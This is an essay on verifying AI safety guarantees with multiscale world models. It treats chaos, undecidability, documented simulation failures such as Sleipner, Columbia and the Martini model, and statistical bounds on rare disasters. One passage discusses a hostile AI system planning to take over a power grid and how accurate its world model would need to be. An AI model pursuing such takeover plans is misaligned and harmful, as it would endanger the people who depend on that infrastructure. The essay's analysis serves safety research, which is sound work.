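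According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), physics-based forecasts gradually lose accuracy after about two weeks. Slow, large patterns can be predicted further ahead. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reported that its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of tropical storms that drifts eastward over several weeks, up to about 27 days ahead.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful predictions at even longer range. But the researchers adjusted each starting state using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster doesn't know. The result suggests how far ahead a model might predict from a much better starting state, though part of the gain may come from the adjustment offsetting errors in the model.

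AI weather models can also underestimate chaos. Palmer describes a test by Selz and Craig, who made the initial difference between two forecasts 1,000 times smaller than usual. The difference grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in the AI model Pangu. The fine-scale errors in such a model's training data are already about as large as they can get, so the model never learns how they grow. An engineer who estimated *L* by disturbing such a model would get a value much too low.

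### What a safety proof has to predict

A safety specification rarely depends on every detail of a flow. If the gas in the nitrogen tank dissipates energy at the same rate as the air in Bandak's example, its metre-wide eddies move at about 0.34 metres per second, and nobody can predict their arrangement much more than ten seconds ahead. But eddies change the pressure only by about the density times the speed squared, which here is less than one pascal, or about a hundred-thousandth of a bar. Even eddies moving at 10 metres per second would change it by only 0.007 bar. A modest pressure margin covers these changes without a forecast of the eddies.

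Other specifications concern probabilities, which chaos can make easier to compute. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and then loses its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. An error of one millionth grows to more than a half in 19 steps, but the number always stays between 0 and 1. If its starting value is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval one millionth wide, the probability that it exceeds 0.9 after 40 steps is 0.1, to within about one millionth. Lorenz similarly proposed that, over the years, small disturbances change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often they occur.

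Statistics don't help when safety depends on one particular outcome. Suppose a plant can vent a toxic gas safely only when the wind blows away from a nearby town, and the wind blows towards the town one day in five. A plan to vent on a fixed date two months from now has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, and a better weather model can't reduce that chance by much. The plan becomes safe only if it includes checking the wind on the day. The tank's controller works this way. It reads the pressure every second, so it needs predictions only for the next few seconds.

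In his thesis for the ARIA programme, Dalrymple asks for guarantees that hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Such a guarantee becomes loose or impossible if tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. This is a good reason to favour applications without that problem, as he does.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the chaos objection by saying that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty. A spread of 50 weather forecasts does this in a simple way. But *Diffusion Deviation and Divergence* (2018) argues that an error in a model's structure prevents reliable probabilities, much as chaos prevents exact forecasts. Running more simulations doesn't correct an error that all of them share. A verifier can allow for such errors with Knightian uncertainty, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, but someone then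 has to show that the set is wide enough.

### Does a dangerous AI need a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, people can presumably build sufficiently accurate world models. The argument has some merit, because an AI system that can't predict the weather three months ahead can't make a reliable plan that depends on it.

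An agent can be reliable without predicting far ahead. A sailor who corrects course after each gust can reach port without forecasting any of them, and an AI system could similarly pursue a goal for years. Engineers can sometimes prove that such corrections will work without having to predict the disturbances. That proof would cover only whether the system reaches its goal, whereas a safety proof must also cover side effects. Planning to take over a power grid requires a model of the grid, but proving that the plan would harm nobody also requires a model of the hospitals, traffic and water supplies that depend on the grid.

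The two tasks also need very different accuracy. A hostile system is extremely dangerous even if its plans fail one time in ten, so it can manage with a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The tank's limit of 1 in 100,000 is 10,000 times stricter. Even if the AI system has an excellent model, that model may be a neural network that nobody can inspect, so it doesn't give people a model with a proven error bound.

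Dalrymple and colleagues add that the chaos objection applies to every approach to AI safety, since they all rely on beliefs about the world that might be wrong. This is true, but chaos affects some approaches more than others. A rule that operators must be able to stop a system within one minute requires predictions for about a minute, while a limit on the harm it does over ten years requires at least reliable statistics for ten years.

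### When no program can find the large-scale behaviour

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. In 2015 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that a basic question about materials is undecidable too.

It concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. The material is modelled as a square grid of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, all by the same rule. It is gapped if the difference stays above some fixed positive value however large the grid becomes. It is gapless if the possible energies just above the lowest get ever closer together as the grid grows. The three mathematicians designed interactions whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program, so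 whether there is a gap depends on whether the program stops. A method that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, extended this result to coarse-graining. Physicists often group neighbouring particles into blocks, discard each block's high-energy states, and treat the blocks as the particles of a new material. Repeating this procedure, called renormalisation, usually leads to a simple model of the large-scale behaviour. For the 2015 material, Watson and colleagues constructed a version with these properties:

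- A computer can carry out each step efficiently.
- Each step preserves whether the material has a gap.
- The steps always lead towards one of two simple models, one gapped and one gapless.
- No program can work out in every case which of the two it will be.

The outcome of a chaotic system could in principle be computed from exact knowledge of its starting state, but here even exact knowledge of every parameter is not enough. Two materials can remain almost identical for many steps, with no program able to calculate how many, and then abruptly head towards different models.

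So in a layered world model, every link could be correct and computable while the final result remained unknown. But the theorem requires an unlimited number of coarse-grainings. The tank has only two, and a computer that can carry out each can carry out both. The definition of a gap similarly refers to grids that grow without limit, whereas a computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite grid. The theorem excludes a general rule for extrapolating, such as "if nothing changes up to a billion particles, nothing will change beyond that".

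### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

Coarse-graining can also make an unpredictable system predictable. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these automata can run any computer program, so questions about their long-run behaviour can be undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many automata, including at least one that can run any program, follow a simpler rule when an observer looks only at blocks of cells.

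In the cellular automaton called rule 146, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Otherwise it turns white. Most starting rows produce an irregular pattern. One coarse-graining divides the row into blocks of three cells, keeps only every third step, and records only whether each block is completely black.

Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. A block is therefore completely black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black three steps before. This law has no error and makes prediction easy, because a stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps until it disappears.

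The law is simple because the summary discards nearly everything. The law could support a proof that no completely black block will ever appear again, but not a proof about the number of individual black cells. This kind of coarse-graining helps a safety case only if the summary keeps everything the specification uses.

### Worst cases and particular systems

An undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but it doesn't show that any particular safe system is impossible to prove safe. For example, no program solves the halting problem, yet it is easy to prove that a loop that counts to 3,600 will stop. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, and a verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof within a set time. Because of undecidability, such a verifier will reject some safe systems, but it won't approve a dangerous one.

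People can't choose how the atmosphere or the human body works, and they can't tell from worst-case theorems whether either is a hard case. For such systems, size is usually a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. For example, questions about the coarsest table for the tank's molecules are decidable because the table is finite, but even that table is far too large to store.

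## What has gone wrong in real multiscale simulations?

Real simulations usually go wrong for more ordinary reasons than chaos or undecidability. In each of six well-documented cases, people linked a detailed description to a coarser one and got a wrong answer or misinterpreted the answer. The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of error from the tank example: coarse-graining, numerical error, wrong inputs and missing physics. One case mainly involves using a model outside its domain of validity, where any of the four can grow unnoticed.

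| Case | Levels linked | Main fault | Error bound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasicontinuum method | atoms, elastic solid | coarse-graining, at the join | for positions, and later for breaking |
| Martini model | atoms, beads | coarse-graining | none |
| Climate models | clouds, global climate | coarse-graining | none |
| National Ignition Campaign | laser and plasma, fusion yield | inputs and missing physics | none |
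| Sleipner A platform | wall joint, whole structure | numerical | a hand calculation would have exposed it |
| Space shuttle Columbia | debris impact, damage to the shuttle | use outside the domain of validity | known limits, which the analysis exceeded |

### Ghost forces between atoms and a continuum

A crack starts when a few atomic bonds break, but nobody can simulate every atom in a metal part. The quasicontinuum method therefore tracks individual atoms near a defect and treats the rest of the material as an elastic continuum. Under an even stretch, the continuum has exactly the same energy as the atoms it replaces.

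The trouble arises where the atomic and continuum descriptions meet. The simplest version of the method adds up an energy for each atom, which includes half the energy of each of its bonds. When a bond crosses from the atomic region into the continuum, the method calculates half of its energy from the true distance between the two atoms and the other half from the local stretch of the continuum. Under a uniform stretch both halves are correct, so the total energy is too. But the halves change differently when a single atom moves, so the forces on the atoms no longer cancel. Researchers call the leftover forces ghost forces.

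*Accuracy of Quasicontinuum Approximations Near Instabilities* (Dobson, Luskin and Ortner, 2009) works out what this does to a chain in which each atom interacts with its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. When the chain is evenly stretched, the net force on every atom should be zero. Instead, a false force equal to half the pull between second neighbours acts on four atoms at each join, pushing the inner two one way and the outer two the other. One bond at the join becomes slightly longer than the rest, which softens it, so the simulated chain breaks too early.

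For the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms, the approximate equations predict that the chain breaks at a stretch of about 10.0 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the atomic model. For softer forces the error is severe. Simulating more of the chain atom by atom does not remove the error, which Dobson and colleagues call "uncontrolled".

An error bound existed by then, but only for the atoms' positions. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*, Dobson and Luskin (2008) had proved that the effects of the ghost forces nearly cancel away from the join, and that the error in the positions shrinks in proportion to the spacing between atoms. The chain could still break early, because it breaks at its weakest bond, and one bond can be too long even when every atom is almost in the right place.

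Researchers first saw the problem in test simulations, for example in poor predictions of when a pair of dislocations (faults in the rows of a crystal) would start to move. Mathematical analysis then explained the problem and confirmed a repair, the "quasi-nonlocal" version of the method, which keeps a second-neighbour bond exact if either end lies in the atomic region. For a chain of 2*N* atoms, its relative error in the breaking stretch is about *C*/*N*². Unlike the constant in the theorem about colliding spheres, *C* is known, and it is only about 1.1 for a very soft force. With 200 atoms the error is about 0.01 per cent. *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) analyses another repair, which computes the forces directly from each region's own law and has no ghost forces.

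These results are for a one-dimensional chain, where the error was at least on the safe side for anyone who wanted to rule out a break. But Dobson and colleagues warn that in two or three dimensions a continuum model can stay stable at loads where the atoms have already given way. They also warn that there were no rigorous results about the coupling for those cases.

### Proteins that stick together

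Martini is a widely used model of biological membranes and the proteins in them. It replaces each group of two to four heavy atoms with a single bead, which makes it fast enough to simulate an entire influenza virus. Its designers tuned the forces between beads so that small molecules divide between water and oil as they do in experiments, but did not check the attraction between whole proteins against measurements.

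Javanainen, Martinez-Seara and Vattulainen (2017), in *Excessive aggregation of membrane proteins in the Martini model*, made that check for two protein segments that sit in a membrane and form pairs. Experimenters had measured the binding energies using fluorescent labels that reveal when two segments are close together.

| Segment | Measured (kJ/mol) | Martini | Martini with 10% weaker attraction |
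|---|---|---|---|
| EphA1 | −15.4 | −29.9 | −15.2 |
| ErbB1 | −10.5 | −39.5 | −15.3 |

The errors are larger than they look because the balance between paired and separate molecules depends exponentially on the binding energy. At the simulated temperature of 303 kelvin, every extra 2.5 kJ/mol multiplies the binding constant by about 2.7. Martini therefore overestimates the binding constant by a factor of about 300 for EphA1 and 100,000 for ErbB1. When Javanainen and colleagues simulated eight copies of each segment, ErbB1 formed one clump of eight and EphA1 formed two clumps of four, whereas both form only pairs in experiments.

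Weakening the attraction between protein beads by 10 per cent corrected most of the energy error, but like any calibration, it may not hold beyond the cases it was fitted to. EphA1 still formed clumps of four. In a separate test with five protein pairs of known structure, the simulated pairs mostly had the wrong shape before the change, and the change didn't systematically improve them. Earlier work on proteins dissolved in water had needed a cut of 60 per cent, so no single correction suits both membrane and water-soluble proteins.

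Nobody had an error bound for any of this. Comparison with experiments exposed the fault, but the experiments have problems too. Published binding energies for glycophorin A, another membrane protein, range from about 13 to 51 kJ/mol depending on the technique and the membrane.

*Martini 3*, the 2021 revision, rebalanced the forces and added new types of bead, and interactions for effects such as hydrogen bonding. It generally predicts more accurately how molecules pack and attract one another. *A blueprint for biomolecular condensation driven by bacterial microcompartment encapsulation peptides* used it to prevent excessive aggregation. But according to *Modulation of α-synuclein aggregation amid diverse environmental perturbation*, the new version still exaggerates the attraction between proteins that have no fixed shape. *Lipid Shape as a Membrane Activity Modulator of a Fusogenic Antimicrobial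 Peptide* kept the older version because the new one may misrepresent how helical peptides pair up.

The revision also made it too easy for lipids, the molecules that form a membrane, to flip from one side of it to the other. Real lipids rarely do this, because they have to cross an energy barrier. Kroutil, Bartoš and colleagues (2025), in *Martini 3 Limitations in Phospholipid Flip-Flop*, calculated this barrier for six lipids. It was significantly lower in Martini 3 than in simulations of every atom, and also lower than in the older Martini 2.2. The gap was especially large for a positively charged lipid. The rate of flipping depends exponentially on the barrier, so lipids in a simulation with too low a barrier change sides far too often.

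Kroutil and colleagues found this error by comparing the coarse model with the level below it. A layered world model needs the same comparison, although comparing two levels can't reveal a fault they share. The comparison also has to be repeated whenever the coarse model is revised, since an error measured for Martini 2.2 doesn't apply to Martini 3.

### Clouds and the "hot" climate models

The boxes of a climate model's grid are much larger than most clouds, so the model needs a closure for them. For CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison project, many groups replaced their closures with more detailed ones. Some of the models then became much more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C across the new models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* reports that about a fifth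 of them gave 5 °C or more. The American model CESM2 gave 5.2 °C, even though its clouds looked more realistic than before.

A climate model can simulate clouds more realistically and still predict warming less accurately, because a small error in how clouds respond to warming can have a large effect. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts of extra heat per square metre, and the planet warms until it sheds that much more heat. If it sheds an extra 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, it warms by 3.9/1.3 = 3 °C. If clouds thin as the air warms and let in more sunlight, the extra heat shed per degree might fall to 0.75 watts, and the warming rises to 5.2 °C. The difference of 0.55 watts is about 1 per cent of the sunlight that clouds reflect. A closure can easily be wrong by that much and still produce clouds that look right.

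E&E News' *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting* describes two tests that made researchers suspicious. One team ran a new model for a past climate, and the results didn't match the records. Another compared several of the models with the warming of recent decades and found that they tended to overestimate it. Both tests give reason to doubt the high sensitivities, though they don't identify the faulty part of the cloud scheme.

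The error can also spread to the next level up. Climate Foresight gives the example of a study in which a high-emissions scenario led to 18 °C of warming by 2300 and a mass extinction of ocean species, an outcome that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Such a study could reach a wrong conclusion even if its ecological part had no errors.

Earlier assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly treated climate models equally and used their average and spread. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* led by Zeke Hausfather, points out that the latest IPCC report instead weights the models by how well they reproduce other evidence. A Carbon Brief guest post by Hausfather and his colleagues describes a drawback. The correction works for global temperature, but people who study local effects need daily weather, rainfall and extremes from individual models,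 which the global correction doesn't supply. They can partly avoid this problem by asking what happens at 2 °C of warming, whenever it arrives, because that removes much of the effect of a model that warms too fast.

The weighting is a sensible response, but it doesn't produce an error bound. The IPCC put climate sensitivity between 2 and 5 °C with a probability of at least 90 per cent, which leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that the true value lies outside that range. A safety case also can't rely on the hot models as cautious over-approximations, because a model that overestimates global warming may still underestimate rainfall or drought in a particular place.

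### Fusion that did not ignite

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a metal can a few millimetres wide. The inside of the can gives off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. Predicting the result requires a chain of models, from laser heating of the metal, through the flow of the collapsing capsule, to the nuclear reactions at its centre.

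According to Laser Focus World's *PHOTONIC FRONTIERS*, theory and computer models predicted that 1.8-megajoule pulses should ignite the fuel. Researchers had developed the models over many years of experiments at lower energy, so the prediction was an extrapolation. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* covers the attempt to test it, which ended without ignition in September 2012.

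The best shots produced about 9 × 10¹⁴ neutrons (roughly 2.5 kilojoules of energy), while unambiguous ignition would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁶ (roughly 140 kilojoules). After the shots, the scientists reran their simulations using what they had learned about each one. The simulated capsules collapsed at about the right speed and time, and most other measurements matched too, but the simulated yield was usually five to ten times too high. Agreement on the intermediate quantities was therefore poor evidence that the simulated yield was right. The fusion rate rises steeply with temperature and density, so an error too small to notice in the collapse can cause a very large error in the yield.

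*Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix* lists the main suspected causes of the gap between simulation and experiment. The collapse was more lopsided than expected, and small ripples on the capsule may have grown more than expected, which can mix cold material into the hot centre. Wrong inputs, such as a wrong estimate of how evenly the X-rays fall on the capsule, can make a simulation underestimate how lopsided the collapse will be. Other effects were missing from the models. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reported that, by February 2015, simulations that included newly identified effects had significantly narrowed the gap. This is encouraging, but the scientists chose those effects after seeing the results, so the better agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

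Nobody had an error bound for the whole chain, and probably nobody could have derived one in 2009, when the models still lacked some of the effects that mattered.

The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, when a shot released about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. That was more than a thousand times the yield of the best shots in the original campaign. The simulations had improved by then, but the experiment had also changed. The facility had replaced the plastic capsule with a diamond one, put less gas in the metal can, narrowed the tube that fills the capsule, and raised the laser energy. Several of these changes made the real implosion more even, and so closer to what a simulation can describe. But yields near the ignition threshold remained hard to predict. A shot in August 2021 released about 1.35 megajoules, and the best attempt to repeat it released only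 about half as much.

### A coarse mesh and a sunken platform

Sleipner A was to be a gas platform in the North Sea, standing on a concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 workers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord when a wall cracked and water poured in. The base sank within 18 minutes and broke up. The total cost was about 700 million dollars.

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Small triangular shafts between the cells were open to the sea, so their walls had to withstand the full pressure of the water. To calculate the forces, the designers divided the structure into 23,000 pieces, or finite elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports that an inquiry by Statoil, the company that ran the gas field, found that the calculated shear forces, which tend to slice through a wall, were only 53 per cent of the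 correct values in the area that failed. An account that draws on a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, attributes this error to an inaccurate finite-element approximation of the shaft walls. The equations for an elastic solid were adequate, but the pieces were too coarse and badly shaped to give an accurate solution at the joints.

This was among the easiest of the six faults to catch, because a hand check takes a minute. Suppose a wall spans 4 metres under 70 metres of water, which presses on it with about 70 tonnes per square metre. A strip of wall one metre high then carries 280 tonnes, and by symmetry each end must support 140. If the computer gives only 53 per cent of that, or 74 tonnes at each end, 132 tonnes are left unsupported, which is physically impossible. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, includes hand calculations of this kind in an exercise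 based on the accident. It also mentions finer meshes and the forces at the corners of the elements, which do balance the applied load.

A load 1.9 times the calculated one is enough to use up the required safety factor of 1.5. A second error also made the design look safer than it was. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, found that the design rules greatly overestimated how much the compression of the wall helped it resist shear. Those rules predicted failure under 120 metres of water. The wall needed to withstand 105 metres to have its safety factor, and it broke at about 65. Their own program, run after the accident, gave 62 metres on its first run. This was not a blind prediction, but it shows that a better model of the concrete was possible at the time.

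Sleipner is therefore mainly a case of numerical error, though the next step of the calculation also had an error of model form. Statoil's investigators concluded that the design would have been unsound even with correct forces, because the joint needed a separate analysis and its reinforcement was badly arranged. According to Collins and colleagues, extending the steel bars could have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. That would probably have saved the platform on the day, but without the required margin.

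The checking procedure also depended on the faulty calculation. Software examined several thousand places in the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, and engineers then checked by hand the places it had marked as critical. Because the program underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it did not mark the ends of these walls. A formal quality assurance process also missed the error. The designers were confident enough in their precision to specify outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. For the replacement, they went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier, and the new base was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993.

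### A formula far outside its tests

When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Over the following weekend, engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage to the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed it in full:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* *ρ*_P^0.27 (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3) / (*S*_T^(1/4) *ρ*_T^(1/6)).

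Here *p* is the depth of the damage, *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the projectile, and *ρ*_P is its density. *V* is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, and *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S*_T and *ρ*_T are the strength and density of the tile. The formula reduces the mechanics of an impact to a few numbers. Its units match only if the constant 0.0195 has peculiar units of its own, which suggests that the formula is a fit to data and that no physical law guarantees how it scales.

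Engineers had tested Crater against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but they estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. The foam's 6-inch diameter was three times the equation's upper limit. Other inputs, including speed, density and the ratio of length to diameter, were within range. For the same speed, angle, foam and tile, the formula predicts damage about 11 times as deep for this piece as for a test cylinder 3/8 of an inch across and 3 inches long, but no test had shown whether that was true.

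Crater predicted alarming damage, deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. Crater had always overpredicted damage in the small tests, so they regarded it as conservative. Crater also left out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason is a real physical argument, though nobody had tested it for such a large object. The first assumes that a property that held inside Crater's domain of validity also holds outside it. In the language of sound abstraction, the engineers treated Crater as an over-approximation for all debris because it had been one for small debris.

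The fatal damage was elsewhere, in the hard carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. The team had a similar formula for these panels, based on tests with ice, and it indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they concluded that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels again, and the managers never received a full account of the uncertainties.

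Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That July, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a wing panel at 237 metres per second. It punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. The board concluded, in findings published by Spaceflight Now, that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for evaluating damage from debris.

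A program that refused to give a result for inputs outside its tested range, or gave one without claiming it was conservative, could have helped. A better error bound for small projectiles would have made no difference. The program would also have to check the right quantities, since the foam would have passed a check on speed, density and shape alone. And a refusal is useful only if someone then looks for the answer another way. Engineers did ask for images of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers declined to obtain them.

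### How often do such simulations fail?

These six cases can't show how often multiscale simulations fail, because investigators write reports on failures and rarely on successes. The software used for Sleipner had already been used to design earlier platforms of the same type, and engineers had routinely used Crater to assess small pieces of ice before Columbia's last flight. Estimating a failure rate would require counting all those uses, including the ones in which the model was wrong but the safety margin was large enough to hide the error. The cases show how errors arise, but they give no reason to think that most multiscale simulations are this bad.

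There is also a bias in the other direction, because people find errors mainly where they can compare a prediction with something else. Fusion yields are easy to measure, so that error showed up immediately. But researchers had used the Martini model for years before anyone carefully compared its binding energies with experiments, and Javanainen and colleagues write that a significant fraction of published Martini studies of membrane proteins show unrealistic clusters. A simulation of something nobody has measured could have an equally large error and not appear in any list of failures.

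## Is a small measured error enough to rule out a rare disaster?

Tests mostly show how well a model predicts common events. A rare disaster hardly affects the average error, so a coarse model can match reality in every ordinary comparison and still underestimate the disaster's probability by a factor of a thousand.

Suppose a model of the nitrogen tank gives a probability of 1 in a million that the tank bursts within an hour, and someone has proved that the model is within 0.001 of the truth in total variation distance. No event's true probability can then differ from the model's by more than 0.001, so the risk of a burst is at most 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000. The real risk could be that high if one delivery of nitrogen in 1,000 contained an impurity that bursts the tank and the model were exact for all the others. An engineer who compared the model with real runs on 100 deliveries would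 then have a 90 per cent chance of noticing nothing wrong.

A small relative entropy gives little protection either. It is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the true probability of each outcome and *Q* is the model's. The average weights each outcome by *P*, so underestimating a rare outcome adds little to it. If the model gives a burst probability *q* and the true one is *p*, the relative entropy *D* satisfies

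*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *D*.

If *q* is 1 in a million and *D* is 0.1 nats, *p* can be as high as 1.2 per cent. To guarantee that *p* is at most 2 in a million, *D* has to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The theorems about molecular motion also bound relative entropy, so they have the same weakness.

### Ratios instead of differences

A bound on the ratio *r* = *P*/*Q* works better, because it limits how far the model can underestimate any outcome, however rare. The Rényi divergence of order *α*, for *α* above 1, measures this ratio:

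*D*_α = ln E_Q[*r*^*α*] / (*α* − 1),

where E_Q is an average over the model's probabilities. As *α* falls towards 1, *D*_α approaches the relative entropy. As *α* grows, outcomes that the model underestimates count for more, and at *α* = ∞ the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Let *A* be the disaster. Its true probability is the model's average of *r* over the outcomes in *A*. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

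*P*(*A*) ≤ *Q*(*A*)^((*α*−1)/*α*) · E_Q[*r*^*α*]^(1/*α*).

By the definition of *D*_α, the last average equals exp((*α* − 1)*D*_α), so

*P*(*A*) ≤ *Q*(*A*)^((*α*−1)/*α*) · exp(((*α* − 1)/*α*) *D*_α).

If the model puts the disaster at 1 in a million and *D*_α is 0.1, the bound depends strongly on the order:

| Order *α* | Upper limit on the true risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,050 in a million |
| 3 | 107 in a million |
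| 5 | 17 in a million |
| 10 | 4.4 in a million |
| ∞ | 1.1 in a million |

At order 2, the limit is no better than the one from total variation. Higher orders give much better limits, but these are harder to establish because *D*_α never decreases as *α* grows.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) proves this bound and a lower one, and uses the order *α* that makes each tightest. The best order is often finite. Suppose the model predicts a bell curve, and the true curve has the same width but lies a tenth of a standard deviation to the right. The ratio of the true density to the predicted one has no upper limit, so *α* = ∞ gives no bound. But *D*_α is *α*/200, and the best order, about 53, shows that a risk the model puts at 1 in a million is at most 1.68 in a million. The true figure is 1.63. The total variation distance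 between the two curves is 0.04, which on its own would limit the risk only to about 4 per cent.

Dupuis and colleagues also ask how much a rare risk changes when a parameter is slightly wrong. For very small shifts of the same bell curve, the relative change in a 1-in-a-million risk is about 4.95 per standard deviation of shift. Their bound on this rate is 5.3. The usual statistical bound, from the Cramér–Rao inequality, is about 1,000 because it is proportional to one over the square root of the probability.

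*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses relative entropy to bound ordinary averages and Rényi divergence to bound quantities that depend mainly on rare outcomes. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) extends the bounds to other such quantities, including the time until a system first leaves a given region.

### Which physical models meet the condition?

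Systems in thermal equilibrium can meet the strictest version, *α* = ∞. The probability of a state with energy *U* is proportional to exp(−*U*/*kT*), where *kT* is the thermal energy. If the model's energy is never wrong by more than *Δ*, this factor is wrong by at most exp(*Δ*/*kT*). The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 can be wrong by the same factor, so the ratio is at most exp(2*Δ*/*kT*). Keeping the logarithm of the ratio below 0.1 requires energies accurate to 0.05 *kT*, or about 0.12 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. The Martini model's binding energies for the two membrane proteins were wrong by 14 and 29 kilojoules per mole. The accuracy requirement also applies to the energy of the entire system, so small errors per molecule can add up to a huge ratio.

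Some models of random motion meet the condition at every finite order. Suppose the model has the right noise strength *σ*, and its drift is never wrong by more than *b*. Then over a run of length *T*,

*D*_α ≤ *α* *b*² *T* / (2*σ*²).

This bound covers events that can happen at any time during the run, such as the pressure ever reaching 10 bar. It still holds if the drift error depends on detail that the model omits. With *b*/*σ* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the right-hand side is *α*/200, so when the predicted risk is 1 in a million, the true risk is again at most 1.68 in a million.

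An error in the noise strength is more serious. Anyone who could watch a path in perfect detail could work out the strength of its noise, so two models with different strengths assign probability 1 to sets of paths that don't overlap, and every *D*_α is infinite. For a single reading, *D*_α can be finite. If the true bell curve is 10 per cent wider than the model's, *D*_α is finite for α below about 5.8, and a predicted risk of 1 in a million is really about 7.8 in a million. But if the true probability of extreme values falls only as a power of their size, while the model assumes a bell curve, *D*_α is infinite for every α above 1.

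Deterministic models also fail, because they assign zero probability to every outcome but one. For example, the averaged equation for a fast and a slow variable gave a zero risk of harm, when the true risk was 4.6 in 10,000.

For the original plant table, a ratio is easy to interpret. The table allows a jump into "over limit" with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ per second, and the one-hour limit of 1 in 100,000 still holds if the true probability is up to 39 per cent higher. It is hard to establish that the true probability is within that margin, because the table allows the event at most once in about 16 years of running, on average.

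### How long would a test have to run?

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, statisticians use the "rule of three" to set a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the failure probability. The limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To show with that confidence that the tank's risk is below 1 in 100,000 per hour, an engineer would need 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a burst. The engineer could spread those hours over many identical tanks, provided that their failures were independent and their conditions matched those of the plant.

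Testing for stricter limits would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight-control program that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

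Another approach is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet its target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy can make failures very rare if the redundant parts fail independently, but showing that they do is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independence would make joint failures about as rare as 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were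 10⁻⁷, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts.

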